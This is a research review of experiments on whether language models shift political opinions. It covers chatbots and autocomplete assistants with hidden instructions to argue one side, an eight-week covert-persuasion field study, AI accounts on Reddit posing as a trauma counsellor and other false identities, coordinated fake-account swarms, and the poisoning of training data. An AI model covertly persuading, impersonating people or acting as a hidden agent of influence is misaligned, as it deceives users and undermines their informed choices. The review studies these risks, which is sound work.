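*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025; since revised) reports a preregistered experiment in which 1,523 Americans each considered four proposals, one each on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each proposal, the researchers randomly assigned them to no conversation, a conversation with a balanced model, or a conversation with a model that leaned liberal or conservative on that topic. In half of the leaning conditions, the model had a hidden instruction to argue for its side, and in the other half it had instructions only to stay on topic and behave naturally. After three minutes of conversation, participants said whether they supported or opposed the proposal.

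Models that behaved naturally had no detectable effect. The estimate was −0.2 percentage points toward the model's side, and the margin of error excluded the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to treat as meaningful. Judging by how the study's other results convert from odds to percentage points, an effect above about 1.5 points is unlikely. The hidden instruction to argue added 10.6 points. The abstract's average effect of 3.5 points across all the leaning models combines both kinds of conversation, and the conversations with the hidden instruction account for it.

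The natural conversations may have contained very little slant, so the result does not prove that people resist it. Aldahoul and colleagues chose the leaning models by the one-word answers they gave to survey questions while playing the role of a voter. A model that answers "oppose" in a survey may still lay out both sides when someone asks about the proposal. In another part of the study, five recent models answered real users' political questions, and a panel of LLM judges rated 64 to 80 percent of the replies as neutral, depending on the model.

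The most likely reason the two studies disagree is that only Potter and colleagues used an instruction to voice opinions. They also tested older models, asked about candidates instead of policies, and used a finer scale that detects small changes. They suggest that longer use would increase the effect, but covert persuasion had little effect on political views when Velez and colleagues tried it over eight weeks of everyday use.

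### Chatbots with a hidden partisan instruction

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) used hidden text to make a version of GPT-3.5 liberal, conservative or neutral. They had 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, work with the model. Participants knew only that they would use AI language models to complete some tasks.

In the first task, participants learned about two obscure topics by questioning the model, and rated their opinions on a seven-point scale before and after. One topic was a cause liberals tend to support, multifamily housing or the Lacey Act of 1900, a law against wildlife trafficking. The other was one conservatives tend to support, a unilateral foreign policy or covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. The table shows the odds of a shift toward the model's side, relative to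 people who talked with the neutral model. A value of 1 means no difference.

| Topic | Participants | Liberal model | Conservative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative cause | Democrats | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Conservative cause | Republicans | 2.2 | 1.2 (not significant) |
| Liberal cause | Democrats | 1.0 (not significant) | 4.2 |
| Liberal cause | Republicans | 0.8 (not significant) | 4.1 |

The slanted models moved people of the opposing party in three of the four cases. Fisher and colleagues attribute the failures to ceiling effects. Republicans already agreed with the conservative causes, so a conservative model had little room to move them further. On the liberal causes, the neutral model moved both parties to the left, and the liberal model did not move them further.

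This second ceiling shows a gap in the design. Every group had a conversation, so every effect is measured against a "neutral" model that was also changing opinions. When that model was checked for slant with the Political Compass Test, it stayed near the centre and declined to take a stance on 76 percent of the statements, but it may have leaned left in ways the test missed. It is also possible that a plain description of the Lacey Act makes most people like it, in which case slant did not cause the shift.

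In the second task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four services. They submitted a first budget to the model, discussed its feedback and then settled on a final budget. The table shows how the budgets changed, in percentage points of the total, when the model opposed the participant's party.

| Service | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
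|---|---|---|
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |

Every change was in the direction of the model's slant. Compared with the neutral model, the changes were significant for both parties in education, for Democrats in veterans' services, and for Republicans in public safety. The other four changes were not significant.

These shifts are large for people who were hearing opposing political views, but the money was imaginary and participants lost nothing by giving way. The task also lent itself to asking for advice. Nearly half of the participants asked the model for its opinion on the budget, compared with about 6 percent in the first task, and people who ask for feedback on a draft usually change something.

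Knowledge of AI might offer some protection against slant. Democrats who said they knew more about AI than most people were less influenced on the conservative causes, and two of the budget results showed weak signs of the same effect. Fisher and colleagues recommend AI education on this basis. The evidence is weak, since participants rated their own knowledge, the study did not randomly assign it, and a few positive results among many comparisons could be due to chance.

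### Writing assistants that favour one side

A writing assistant can add slant to text that goes out under the user's name. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 Americans wrote a post of at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote unaided. The others saw grey text continuing their sentence whenever they paused for about a second and a half, and they could accept it word by word with the tab key. GPT-3 generated this text under hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good for society or that it is bad. Because the model tended to follow the writer's own opinion, the researchers repeated the instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. Raters judged that 86 percent of the complete sentences the model suggested took the intended side.

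People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue in a given sentence that social media is good, and those whose assistant was critical were twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Haste explains part of this, since the effect on the text was about half as large among people who spent four to six minutes writing as among those who finished in under 160 seconds. People wrote 63 percent of their sentences without any help from the model, and most did not simply accept every suggestion.

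Each assistant also shifted participants' stated opinions by about 0.2 standard deviations. In a survey after the task, 45 percent of people with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35 percent of the control group.

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this up in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026). Dolan's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026) reports that 1,485 people in the first experiment wrote about standardised testing in schools, some of them with suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured the tests. Their opinions were nearly half a point closer to the model's side on a five-point scale than those of people who wrote alone. Chatbots that argued openly in the benchmark by Chen and colleagues had only a slightly larger effect on a scale of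 the same length. It is surprising that autocomplete comes close, though the comparison is rough because the issues differ.

The second experiment had 1,097 participants and used GPT-4. The researchers measured opinions weeks beforehand, then had people write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Opinions again moved toward the assistant's side, while the control group's opinions did not change. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view", and the assistant completed the sentence with the claim that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment.

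All of these assistants were designed to have a strong slant. Jakesch and colleagues chose one to find out whether such an influence was possible. The IssueBench results suggest that real assistants may well have a milder slant, but none of these experiments tested whether a milder, default slant changes what users believe.

### Noticing the slant, and being warned of it

Many people did not notice even a strong slant. In the social media experiment, 10 percent of those whose assistant shared their opinion said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30 percent of those whose assistant contradicted them. More than half of the people in the second group still called the assistant balanced. Science News reports that about three quarters of the people who received slanted suggestions in the later experiments found them "reasonable and balanced".

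Participants recognised slant more often in the conversations run by Fisher and colleagues, where 54 percent of those who talked with a partisan model said it was probably or definitely biased. These participants were influenced about as much as those who did not notice the bias. The comparison may understate how much noticing bias helps, because participants were asked about it after the conversation. Someone the model has persuaded has less reason to call it biased, so the two groups may have differed in more than whether they noticed the bias.

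Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran a better test, randomly choosing some participants to warn about the assistant before they wrote and others to tell afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift. Mor Naaman, who worked on both sets of experiments, said "Nothing helped" in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

News accounts describe the warnings differently. Dolan writes that they explicitly mentioned the tool's bias, while Science News compares the wording to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. A writer can't tell from a general notice which way to correct, so a warning that the assistant will argue against the death penalty is easier to act on. With about 1,100 people split across several conditions and four topics, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit from the warnings.

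### Facts, framing and borrowed words

A slanted reply can influence users by leaving out facts, framing the same facts differently, or getting them to express the view themselves, though the evidence for each is uneven.

Framing is the best documented kind of slant in the models' text. Fisher and colleagues had GPT-4 label the budget conversations. The liberal, conservative and neutral models used similar rhetorical techniques, such as appeals to values and authority, but framed the budget differently. The conservative model's replies focused more on security and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal model's focused more on fairness and vulnerable residents. A single hidden instruction produced both the framing and everything else about the replies, so the labels don't show that framing changed the budgets.

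The model had more opportunity to slant its answers by selecting facts in the task on obscure topics. Four out of five participants began by asking what the topic was, as they might ask a search engine, and many then asked for pros and cons. A person who has never heard of covenant marriage can't tell which drawback the model left out. None of the experiments in this section varied only the facts while keeping the framing constant.

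The writing experiments offer the clearest evidence that information alone does not explain why opinions change. In the study of standardised testing, one group read the model's arguments as a list before writing unaided, and the list changed opinions less than the autocomplete suggestions did. Attention could explain part of the difference, because people saw the list once, while the suggestions reappeared whenever writers paused to think of something to say.

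Jakesch and colleagues add that the assistant slanted people's text by about the same amount from the first sentence to the last, whereas good arguments should have convinced them gradually. This is weaker evidence, because the text includes suggested words that people may have accepted without believing them.

Dolan quotes Williams-Ceci on three ways writing could change belief. People may adjust their opinion to match what they have written, infer their opinion from it, or think of one side's arguments more easily. About 30 percent of the people who got suggestions accepted none, and their opinions shifted too. That fits the third explanation best, since they put none of the suggested text into their essays. However, the suggestions could still have influenced what they typed, and people who decline every suggestion are not a random sample of writers.

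### Effects by topic and party

Steered models influenced people on well-known national controversies as well as on unfamiliar causes and an imaginary budget. In the experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, the combined effect of natural and steered conversations was largest on taxes, smaller on gun control and immigration, and not statistically significant on policing. The differences between topics are small compared with their margins of error.

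The studies disagree about whether people resist a model that argues against their party. Fisher and colleagues found that partisans readily moved toward the opposing party's model. Aldahoul and colleagues had predicted that the model's side would make no difference, but participants moved less when it argued against their own party. Their pilot study had suggested the opposite, so they say the finding needs replication. If it holds, the choice of topics could explain the disagreement. Most Americans know their party's position on guns and immigration and can discount a model that contradicts it, but few know its position on the Lacey Act.

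## Whether suspicion, warnings and labels weaken the effect

Warning people about bias did not protect them from slanted autocomplete suggestions. In conversations, some warnings have cut a chatbot's effect by roughly half, while others have made no difference. Telling people that a machine wrote a text does little to make it less persuasive, but people resist more when they learn that a chatbot is trying to change their minds or favours the other party.

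### Knowing the author

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. They randomly told participants that an "expert AI model" had written the text, that a human policy expert had written it, or nothing about the author. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.7 points out of 100, and the labels made no significant difference. The margin of error for the AI label, compared with no label, is about two points either way, so the label could have cut the effect by up to a fifth.

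Nearly 95 percent of the people who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief does not explain the result. The word "expert" might explain it, since it could have offset any distrust of machines. Gallegos and colleagues also chose issues on which few people have firm views.

Some earlier findings seem to conflict with this one. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people rated arguments as less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI rather than a human. But such ratings do not measure whether people changed their opinions. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a more direct exception, a study of 554 people in which conversations with an LLM reduced belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories more when participants thought they were talking to a human.

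Labels on AI-made images do reduce belief in what the images imply, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations (SD) in the two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*. A photograph loses its value as evidence that something happened if a machine made it, whereas an argument, such as the case for paying student-athletes, is equally strong whoever wrote it.

### Knowing the motive

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared the effects of knowing that a chatbot is AI and knowing that it is meant to persuade, in an experiment with GPT-5.6 Terra. All participants talked with the same chatbot, which the researchers presented as outreach from a campaign for the policy. Some saw the European Union's "AI generated" badge before the conversation and a banner during it. Others saw these labels and also read that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and hide this aim, along with the text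 of the instructions.

| What participants saw | Rise in support (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label, aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The label gave people little new information, since 98 percent of those who saw no label also said they had talked with an AI chatbot. The motive was only partly new, because everyone knew a campaign was behind the conversation. Some participants may have reacted mainly to the attempt to hide the aim. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the same people saw the aim, the method and the instruction to conceal.

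A disclosure like this depends on the campaign's honesty. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a general warning that anyone could issue. Participants read that LLMs make honest mistakes, may emphasise one side of an issue, and can be prompted to persuade or manipulate. They then talked with a model instructed to shift their views.

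Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced opinion change by 48 percent (uncertainty range 37 to 60 percent) across two experiments. In the first, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 topics, including the death penalty and the minimum wage, with Grok 4.5. Some participants in the second experiment also learned which side the model would argue, but this made no detectable difference, perhaps because the side becomes obvious once the conversation starts.

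### Why only the warning comparison is causal

The model nearly always argued against the participant's starting opinion, and no comparison group skipped the conversation. Some extreme first answers are flukes, and people who gave them would tend to answer less extremely the second time even if nothing had persuaded them. The before-and-after change therefore includes this drift as well as any persuasion.

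Suppose unwarned people move 8 points toward the model's side and warned people move 5, and 2 points of each change are drift. Subtracting 5 from 8 cancels the drift, so the remaining 3 points are the effect of the warning.

The percentage reduction is less reliable than the difference in points. In this example, the warning removed half of the real persuasion (3 of 6 points), but dividing by the raw change gives only 38 percent (3 of 8), so drift makes the warning look weaker than it is.

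Small groups in the second experiment could also make the warning's effect look stronger. Each combination of topic and condition had only about 27 people. If the unwarned group on one topic happens to change its views a lot, the warning's percentage effect on that topic looks both larger and more precise, so it gets more weight in the average.

Warnings reduced opinion change by 2.1 points, while unwarned participants moved by about 8.4 points. That is a reduction of about a quarter rather than a half, probably because the two averages weight the experiments differently. The warnings very likely worked, but "about half" is only a rough estimate of how much they reduced the effect.

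Participants who had read that a chatbot might try to sway them may also have been reluctant to admit that it had. The first housing experiment partly guards against this, because one of its five outcomes was a choice of which organisation should receive a $100 donation, but the published result combines that choice with four opinion questions.

### Accusations of partisan bias

A politician who calls a chatbot biased also gives people a reason to distrust it. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested such accusations on 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject:

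- the federal government should cut spending in hard times, as a household must;
- rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing;
- each job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen;
- trade deficits are bad because they cost factories and jobs;
- tax cuts pay for themselves;
- buying American-made products makes the country wealthier.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. GPT-4.1 then tried to talk each person out of one belief over three rounds of conversation, with instructions not to make up evidence. The table shows how much less the conversation reduced agreement with the belief in each group than in the control group.

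| Group | What participants saw first | Loss of persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A waiting screen | – |
| General notice | AI companies try to reduce bias, but no system is perfectly neutral | 2% (not significant) |
| Light accusation | ChatGPT's training data favours the opposing party | 23% |
| Strong accusation | The same, plus the politics of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photo of him with an opposing politician | 28% |

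Agreement fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 in the control group and by 0.86 points after the strong accusation, a 28 percent smaller drop. The margin of error on that 28 percent runs from 16 to 40 percent, so the details about Altman may have added nothing. The share of people who abandoned their belief completely was 34 percent in the control group and 22 percent after the strong accusation.

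The strong accusation had a clear effect on four topics and almost none on the other two, but each topic had too few participants to establish whether the topics really differed. The effect was slightly larger among Democrats than Republicans, but this difference could also be due to chance. The effect did not vary detectably with how strongly people identified with their party or whether the belief matched their party's position.

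The general notice probably failed because of its wording. It said that companies work to reduce bias and told participants to treat the answers as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth". This suggests that the source is honest but makes mistakes. The general warning in Orchinik and Rand's experiments did not name a side either, but it raised the possibility of manipulation. So suspecting a motive seems to matter even when people don't know which side it favors.

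### How people resist

DiGiuseppe and Robison tested whether people who distrust a chatbot stop paying attention or argue with it. They had an LLM compare the conversations in pairs and pick the participant who argued more, then do the same for dismissiveness. Each conversation was compared about 30 times per trait. After the strong accusation, people wrote more and argued more but were not detectably more dismissive.

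Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found much the same. Among people who had read about the chatbot's aim, 15.5 percent used a phrase of open disagreement, such as "not convinced", compared with 7.1 percent of those who saw no label. The informed group also reported thinking of more counterarguments and stayed in the conversation slightly longer, but they were not significantly angrier.

Both experiments required participants to complete a minimum number of rounds. Outside a study, a suspicious person can close the window or never open the chatbot. The results cover only resistance during a conversation, so they could understate the total effect of suspicion.

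### Chatbots that defy partisan expectations

A chatbot can also declare a party and then take a position that the user may not expect. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each chose an issue, described their position and discussed it with a chatbot. The researchers randomised whether the chatbot claimed to belong to the participant's party or the other one, and whether it agreed with the participant.

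Participants rated their warmth toward each party from 0 to 100. The gap between the two ratings was 5.3 points smaller among people who talked with an agreeing chatbot from the other party than among people who talked with an agreeing chatbot from their own, mainly because they felt warmer toward the other party. Among people who talked with a disagreeing chatbot from their own party, the gap was 3.1 points smaller than in the same comparison group, because they felt cooler toward their own party.

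Most partisans would expect a chatbot from the other party to disagree with them, and one that did also narrowed the gap by 3.0 points. But this effect disappeared when the researchers included only people who had correctly identified the chatbot's position.

None of the conversations made participants' own positions more or less extreme. Even a chatbot that shared their party but disagreed with them did not detectably weaken their views. Participants may have been hard to persuade because they had picked issues that mattered to them. Every chatbot had a party affiliation, so the experiment cannot show whether declaring one makes a chatbot less persuasive than staying neutral.

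At least four weeks later, almost all the differences between the groups had disappeared. Participants were most satisfied with the chatbot that shared both their party and their opinion, so a company that wants satisfied users has little reason to offer the other kinds. A chatbot that corrects false beliefs also couldn't win people over by agreeing with them, because it has to contradict what they think.

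### The cost to accurate corrections

Suspicion helps people resist a misleading campaign, but it can also keep them from giving up false beliefs. The accusations in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment made a chatbot instructed to be truthful less effective at correcting economic misconceptions. Out of every hundred people, about 12 fewer gave up the belief entirely. The same distrust could weaken the conversations that reduce belief in conspiracy theories, although none of these experiments tested that.

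Some participants may have been reasonable to argue back. Whether a government should cut spending in hard times depends partly on priorities, and the researchers left the model to work out what economists agree on.

Ideally, a warning would make people reject bad arguments and still accept good ones. No experiment here compared a warning's effect on an honest chatbot with its effect on a deceptive one. Orchinik and Rand's warning did not significantly reduce general trust in AI. The estimated drop was 0.8 points out of 100, and the margin of error allows a drop of up to 2.4. DiGiuseppe and Robison's strong accusation lowered trust in chatbots by 0.10 standard deviations and made people less willing to use ChatGPT to challenge their opinions again.

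*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* reports that such labels similarly make people doubt headlines, even when the headlines are true or written by a person. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, participants who learned the chatbot's aim found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for the campaign. A health agency that openly used a chatbot to promote vaccination might face the same reaction.

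Accusing a model of bias can make it less persuasive even when the evidence for that bias is weak. Most tests find that models lean left, but Democrats who read that ChatGPT's training data leaned right became harder to persuade. So did Republicans who read that it leaned left. Both warnings also included true facts about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Republicans read that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had donated to Joe Biden's campaign, while Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund.

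Politicians already accuse AI developers of bias. On 1 December 2026, Vice President JD Vance alleged that the creators of nearly every major AI model build progressive, secular views into its answers, according to webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026). He made the claim in a speech about the Republicans' direction after a bad midterm, as Molloy (2026) notes in *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well*.

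Democrats can also point to material that suggests political bias in chatbots. A letter from the Office of Senator Markey quotes Grok output stating that xAI "tried to train me to appeal to the right". Such output is easy to quote, but a chatbot's account of its own training is poor evidence of how it was trained.

The effect of a speech is harder to predict than the effect of a message shown on a screen just before a conversation. Listeners may have forgotten the speech by the time they use a chatbot, or they may have already heard the accusation many times. Politicians also send mixed signals. Trump has often called AI "woke" but has embraced the technology. In a Harris poll about AI in general, reported by Axios (2026), 44 percent of Republicans said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year, compared with 35 percent of Democrats. But in DiGiuseppe and Robison's control group,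 Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party.

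## Persuasion in everyday use and its likely effect on public opinion

Nearly all the large persuasive effects come from experiments in which researchers paid people to discuss a political topic with a chatbot. Most everyday chatbot use isn't about politics, so a chatbot instructed to persuade its users would first need a chance to bring up the topic. Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot service to find out how much such a chatbot could change users' views in ordinary use.

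### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In summer 2026 the researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 joined. The service ran on DeepSeek V3.2, with Claude Sonnet 5 as an option, and offered web search, file uploads and voice conversations, much like commercial chatbots. Participants had about four weeks to get used to it.

The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. For eight weeks, 1,422 people used an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view on universal basic income. Another 1,106 used the ordinary assistant. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary assistant, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey. Everyone could earn $4 for each week they held at least ten conversations.

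The hidden instruction told the assistant to wait until a conversation touched on a subject such as jobs, taxes or automation. The assistant could then add one or two sentences for or against a basic income, at most once per conversation. A user who asked about retraining after a layoff might get ordinary advice and then a remark that a guaranteed monthly payment would make the change less risky.

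| | Eight weeks of covert arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on opinion (SD) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Effect on a five-point scale (points) | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Effect on support for $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 (not significant) | 21 |
| Median words about basic income per conversation | 54 | 212 |

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero. Its margin of error runs from 0 to 0.07 SD, and it counts as significant because the researchers had preregistered a one-sided test, which tests only for movement toward the side argued. They also asked one question about basic income every week and detected no effect in any of the seven weekly surveys.

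### Why rarity does not explain the whole gap

Over the eight weeks, the assistant mentioned basic income at least once to 60 percent of the covert group. After five weeks the share was only a third, so the researchers added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. They estimate that reaching 60 percent would otherwise have taken 11 more weeks. Basic income came up in only about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations.

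A mention is not always an argument for the assigned side. Among people who answered the final survey, being in the covert group raised the share who had heard that side argued by 51 percentage points. The average effect of 0.034 SD covers the whole group, including people who heard nothing. If the hidden instruction changed opinions only through conversations that argued the assigned side, the effect on the people it reached was

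0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.067 SD,

or 0.068 SD with unrounded figures. That is less than a fifth of the effect of one open conversation. Had the people reached moved by 0.36 SD, the group average would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18 SD, which is five times what the researchers found. Rarity therefore accounts for a halving of the effect, and the remaining fivefold difference must come from something else.

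Some of that difference may be because the effect fades with time. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, but the final survey could come weeks after a covert argument. For people whose conversations had offered an opening for basic income in the 24 hours before that survey, the same division gives 0.14 SD. These people were not a random sample, but the figure suggests that fading could explain a factor of about two. Much of the rest could be because the covert arguments were short.

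Repetition did not visibly increase persuasion. The researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings for persuasion they would give the assistant. The third with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but their opinions moved no further. This is weak evidence against an added effect from repetition, because the margin of error includes an extra effect about as large as the average effect itself.

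An earlier test on the same service shows that a hidden instruction can shift opinion when the subject does come up. In July, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. Some got an assistant instructed to argue that social media is good for mental health, and others got a balanced one. The slanted assistant moved opinion by 0.17 SD. Three weeks later the effect was 0.10 SD, and after about nine weeks it was no longer detectable. The test was not preregistered, but it is closer than the basic income experiment to what happens when someone brings a political question to a slanted chatbot.

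### Users' reactions and the limits of the experiment

People in the covert group rated the service as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, by 0.12 and 0.13 SD. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by 0.11 SD each. Velez and colleagues conclude that covert persuasion could drive away a company's users. The evidence for this is thin, because neither trust in the service nor the number of messages people sent fell measurably.

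The experiment probably made persuasion easier than it would be in practice. Few Americans have firm views on basic income, and the subject fits naturally into conversations about work and money. Payment and the news digest also created opportunities to persuade. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election.

Other features of the study may also have reduced the effect. A company could tell its model to raise a topic more often, argue at greater length or rely on biased sources, and could train it to persuade. Participants also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information. A company could also push users left or right in general instead of on one issue, which would give it far more opportunities to influence them. But this would affect answers on many topics, so outsiders who regularly put the same questions to the chatbot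 would be more likely to notice.

### The unauthorised experiment on Reddit

An earlier field experiment reported much larger effects, but its participants did not know they were in it. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters can award a "delta" to a commenter who makes them reconsider.

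*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's preliminary summary, describes how the accounts worked. The system drafted 16 replies to each post, an LLM judge chose one in a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked it for harmful content. The researchers randomly assigned each post one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies earned a delta on 17 percent of posts. Replies tailored to the author's personal traits, which another LLM had guessed from the author's Reddit history, earned one on 18 percent. Replies from a model trained on earlier successful comments earned one on 9 percent. The rate for human comments was 3 percent. The researchers claimed that their models surpassed all known benchmarks of human persuasiveness.

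The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. They objected that nobody had consented and that the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The team apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but argued that the subject's importance justified it. The university formally warned the lead researcher and at first defended publication, saying the insights were important and the risks minimal.

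Reddit called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and made legal demands, 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports. The university then said the researchers had decided on their own not to publish, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025). Its faculty ethics committee plans to consult online communities before similar experiments in future, SWI swissinfo.ch reports.

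The results never went through peer review, and the comparison with human commenters is the weakest part. The researchers did not randomly assign posts to human commenters. The human rate covers ordinary first-level comments, including careless ones, while each AI comment was selected as the best of 16 drafts. The team also excluded posts that were later deleted, which reduced the sample from 1,061 to 478. If posters who found the replies unconvincing were more likely to delete their posts, the AI success rates are too high. The Decoder reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or about 8 percent, but for a different set of comments.

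A delta is also a public courtesy, given on a forum where people ask to hear the other side. It can acknowledge just one good point, and nobody measured opinions before and after. The false identities make the result even harder to interpret. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of 1,532 of the comments, reports that users objected mainly to invented professional authority, personal trauma and group membership. A reader who awards a delta to a supposed trauma counsellor may be responding more to the credentials than to the argument.

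The comparison between generic and tailored replies is more reliable because the researchers randomised it. Its result matches those of the survey experiments that found little benefit from personal details. According to the summary, no user said they suspected that AI had written the comments. This shows that AI accounts could pass as people for months on a forum devoted to close argument, but not that they changed many minds.

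### Coordinated fake accounts

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that the greater danger comes from many such accounts acting together. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep their identities and memories over time, pursue a shared goal in varied styles, adapt to people's responses, need little human supervision and can work across platforms.

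A swarm of accounts run by one operator can sway people even if none of the accounts writes persuasively. Suppose a resident undecided about a rent cap sees forty accounts, apparently belonging to a nurse, a landlord, a student and others, all saying they have come to support it. The resident may conclude that the city is moving that way for good reasons. Their agreement would be real evidence if forty people had reached the view independently, but with one operator behind them, the forty accounts are no better evidence than one.

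Schroeder and colleagues call these harms conditional. They acknowledge that when Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake Twitter accounts in 2016, one percent of users saw 70 percent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They attribute this to the cost and slowness of an operation run by people, both of which AI could reduce. But limited reach may also explain the result, and posting more does not automatically reach new readers.

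The evidence so far shows that AI helps propagandists produce more, but not that it gives them more influence, as with DC Weekly, the Russian propaganda site that Wack and colleagues studied. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) reports that AI has made influence campaigns faster and larger, whereas researchers had expected it to make them more sophisticated. *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (Axios, 2025) describes leaked documents suggesting that the Chinese company GoLaxy uses generative AI to build influence operations aimed at Taiwan and Hong Kong. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) reports that Iranian state propagandists have used Claude to plan their campaigns. It is still unclear whether such campaigns change public opinion.

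In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) goes further and argues that such operations don't work. None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads, and many operations wrote replies to their own posts because nobody else did. But this argument relies on operations that somebody caught, and a swarm that blended in as well as the Zurich accounts might never appear in a report.

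Fake text can also influence people who never read it, by changing the answers of language models trained on it. Schroeder and colleagues cite the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of rarely visited domains, apparently so that AI companies will collect them as training data. Waight and colleagues' experiments on Chinese state media make this plausible, since a few thousand scripted articles were enough to shift a small model's answers.

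### Control by a few companies

A company that runs a popular chatbot already has its users' attention and doesn't need fake accounts to reach them. Vargiu and Nai therefore regard control over persuasive AI as a fundamental question, and they call for rules on how companies train and optimise models as well as on the text the models produce.

The basic income experiment allows a rough estimate of how much one hidden instruction could shift a vote. Suppose 40 percent of voters use one company's chatbot, and half of them oppose a ballot measure that the company favours. If covert arguments persuade 1 in 100 of those opponents, 0.2 percent of all voters change sides. Each switch takes a vote from one side and adds it to the other, so the gap between the two sides changes by 0.4 percentage points. If the arguments persuade 3.7 in 100, the upper end of the experiment's margin of error, the gap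 changes by about 1.5 points.

Shifts of that size would change only very close results, but close results are common enough for the risk to matter. The estimate also assumes that voters' views on the issue are as easy to change as views on basic income. Views on presidential candidates would probably shift less, but a model that argued more often and at greater length might have a larger effect on voters.

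### Scarce attention and opposing campaigns

A campaign without its own chatbot has to get people to talk to one. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with an LLM, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. At those rates, a campaign with $1 million would persuade about 13,000 to 21,000 voters with an LLM instead of 10,000. The saving is useful, but much smaller than the near-zero cost of generating text might suggest.

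Tadepalli reports that in one campaign's text-message canvassing for the 2026 midterms, only 1.7 percent of targeted voters, or 1,700 per 100,000, responded to the chatbot. In the American election experiment by Lin and colleagues, each side's chatbot moved the stated vote by about 1.5 points at most. If the texts worked equally well on those who replied, the campaign would have gained about 25 voters per 100,000 contacted. More persuasive models would raise that number only slowly, because about 98 percent of the targeted voters never replied.

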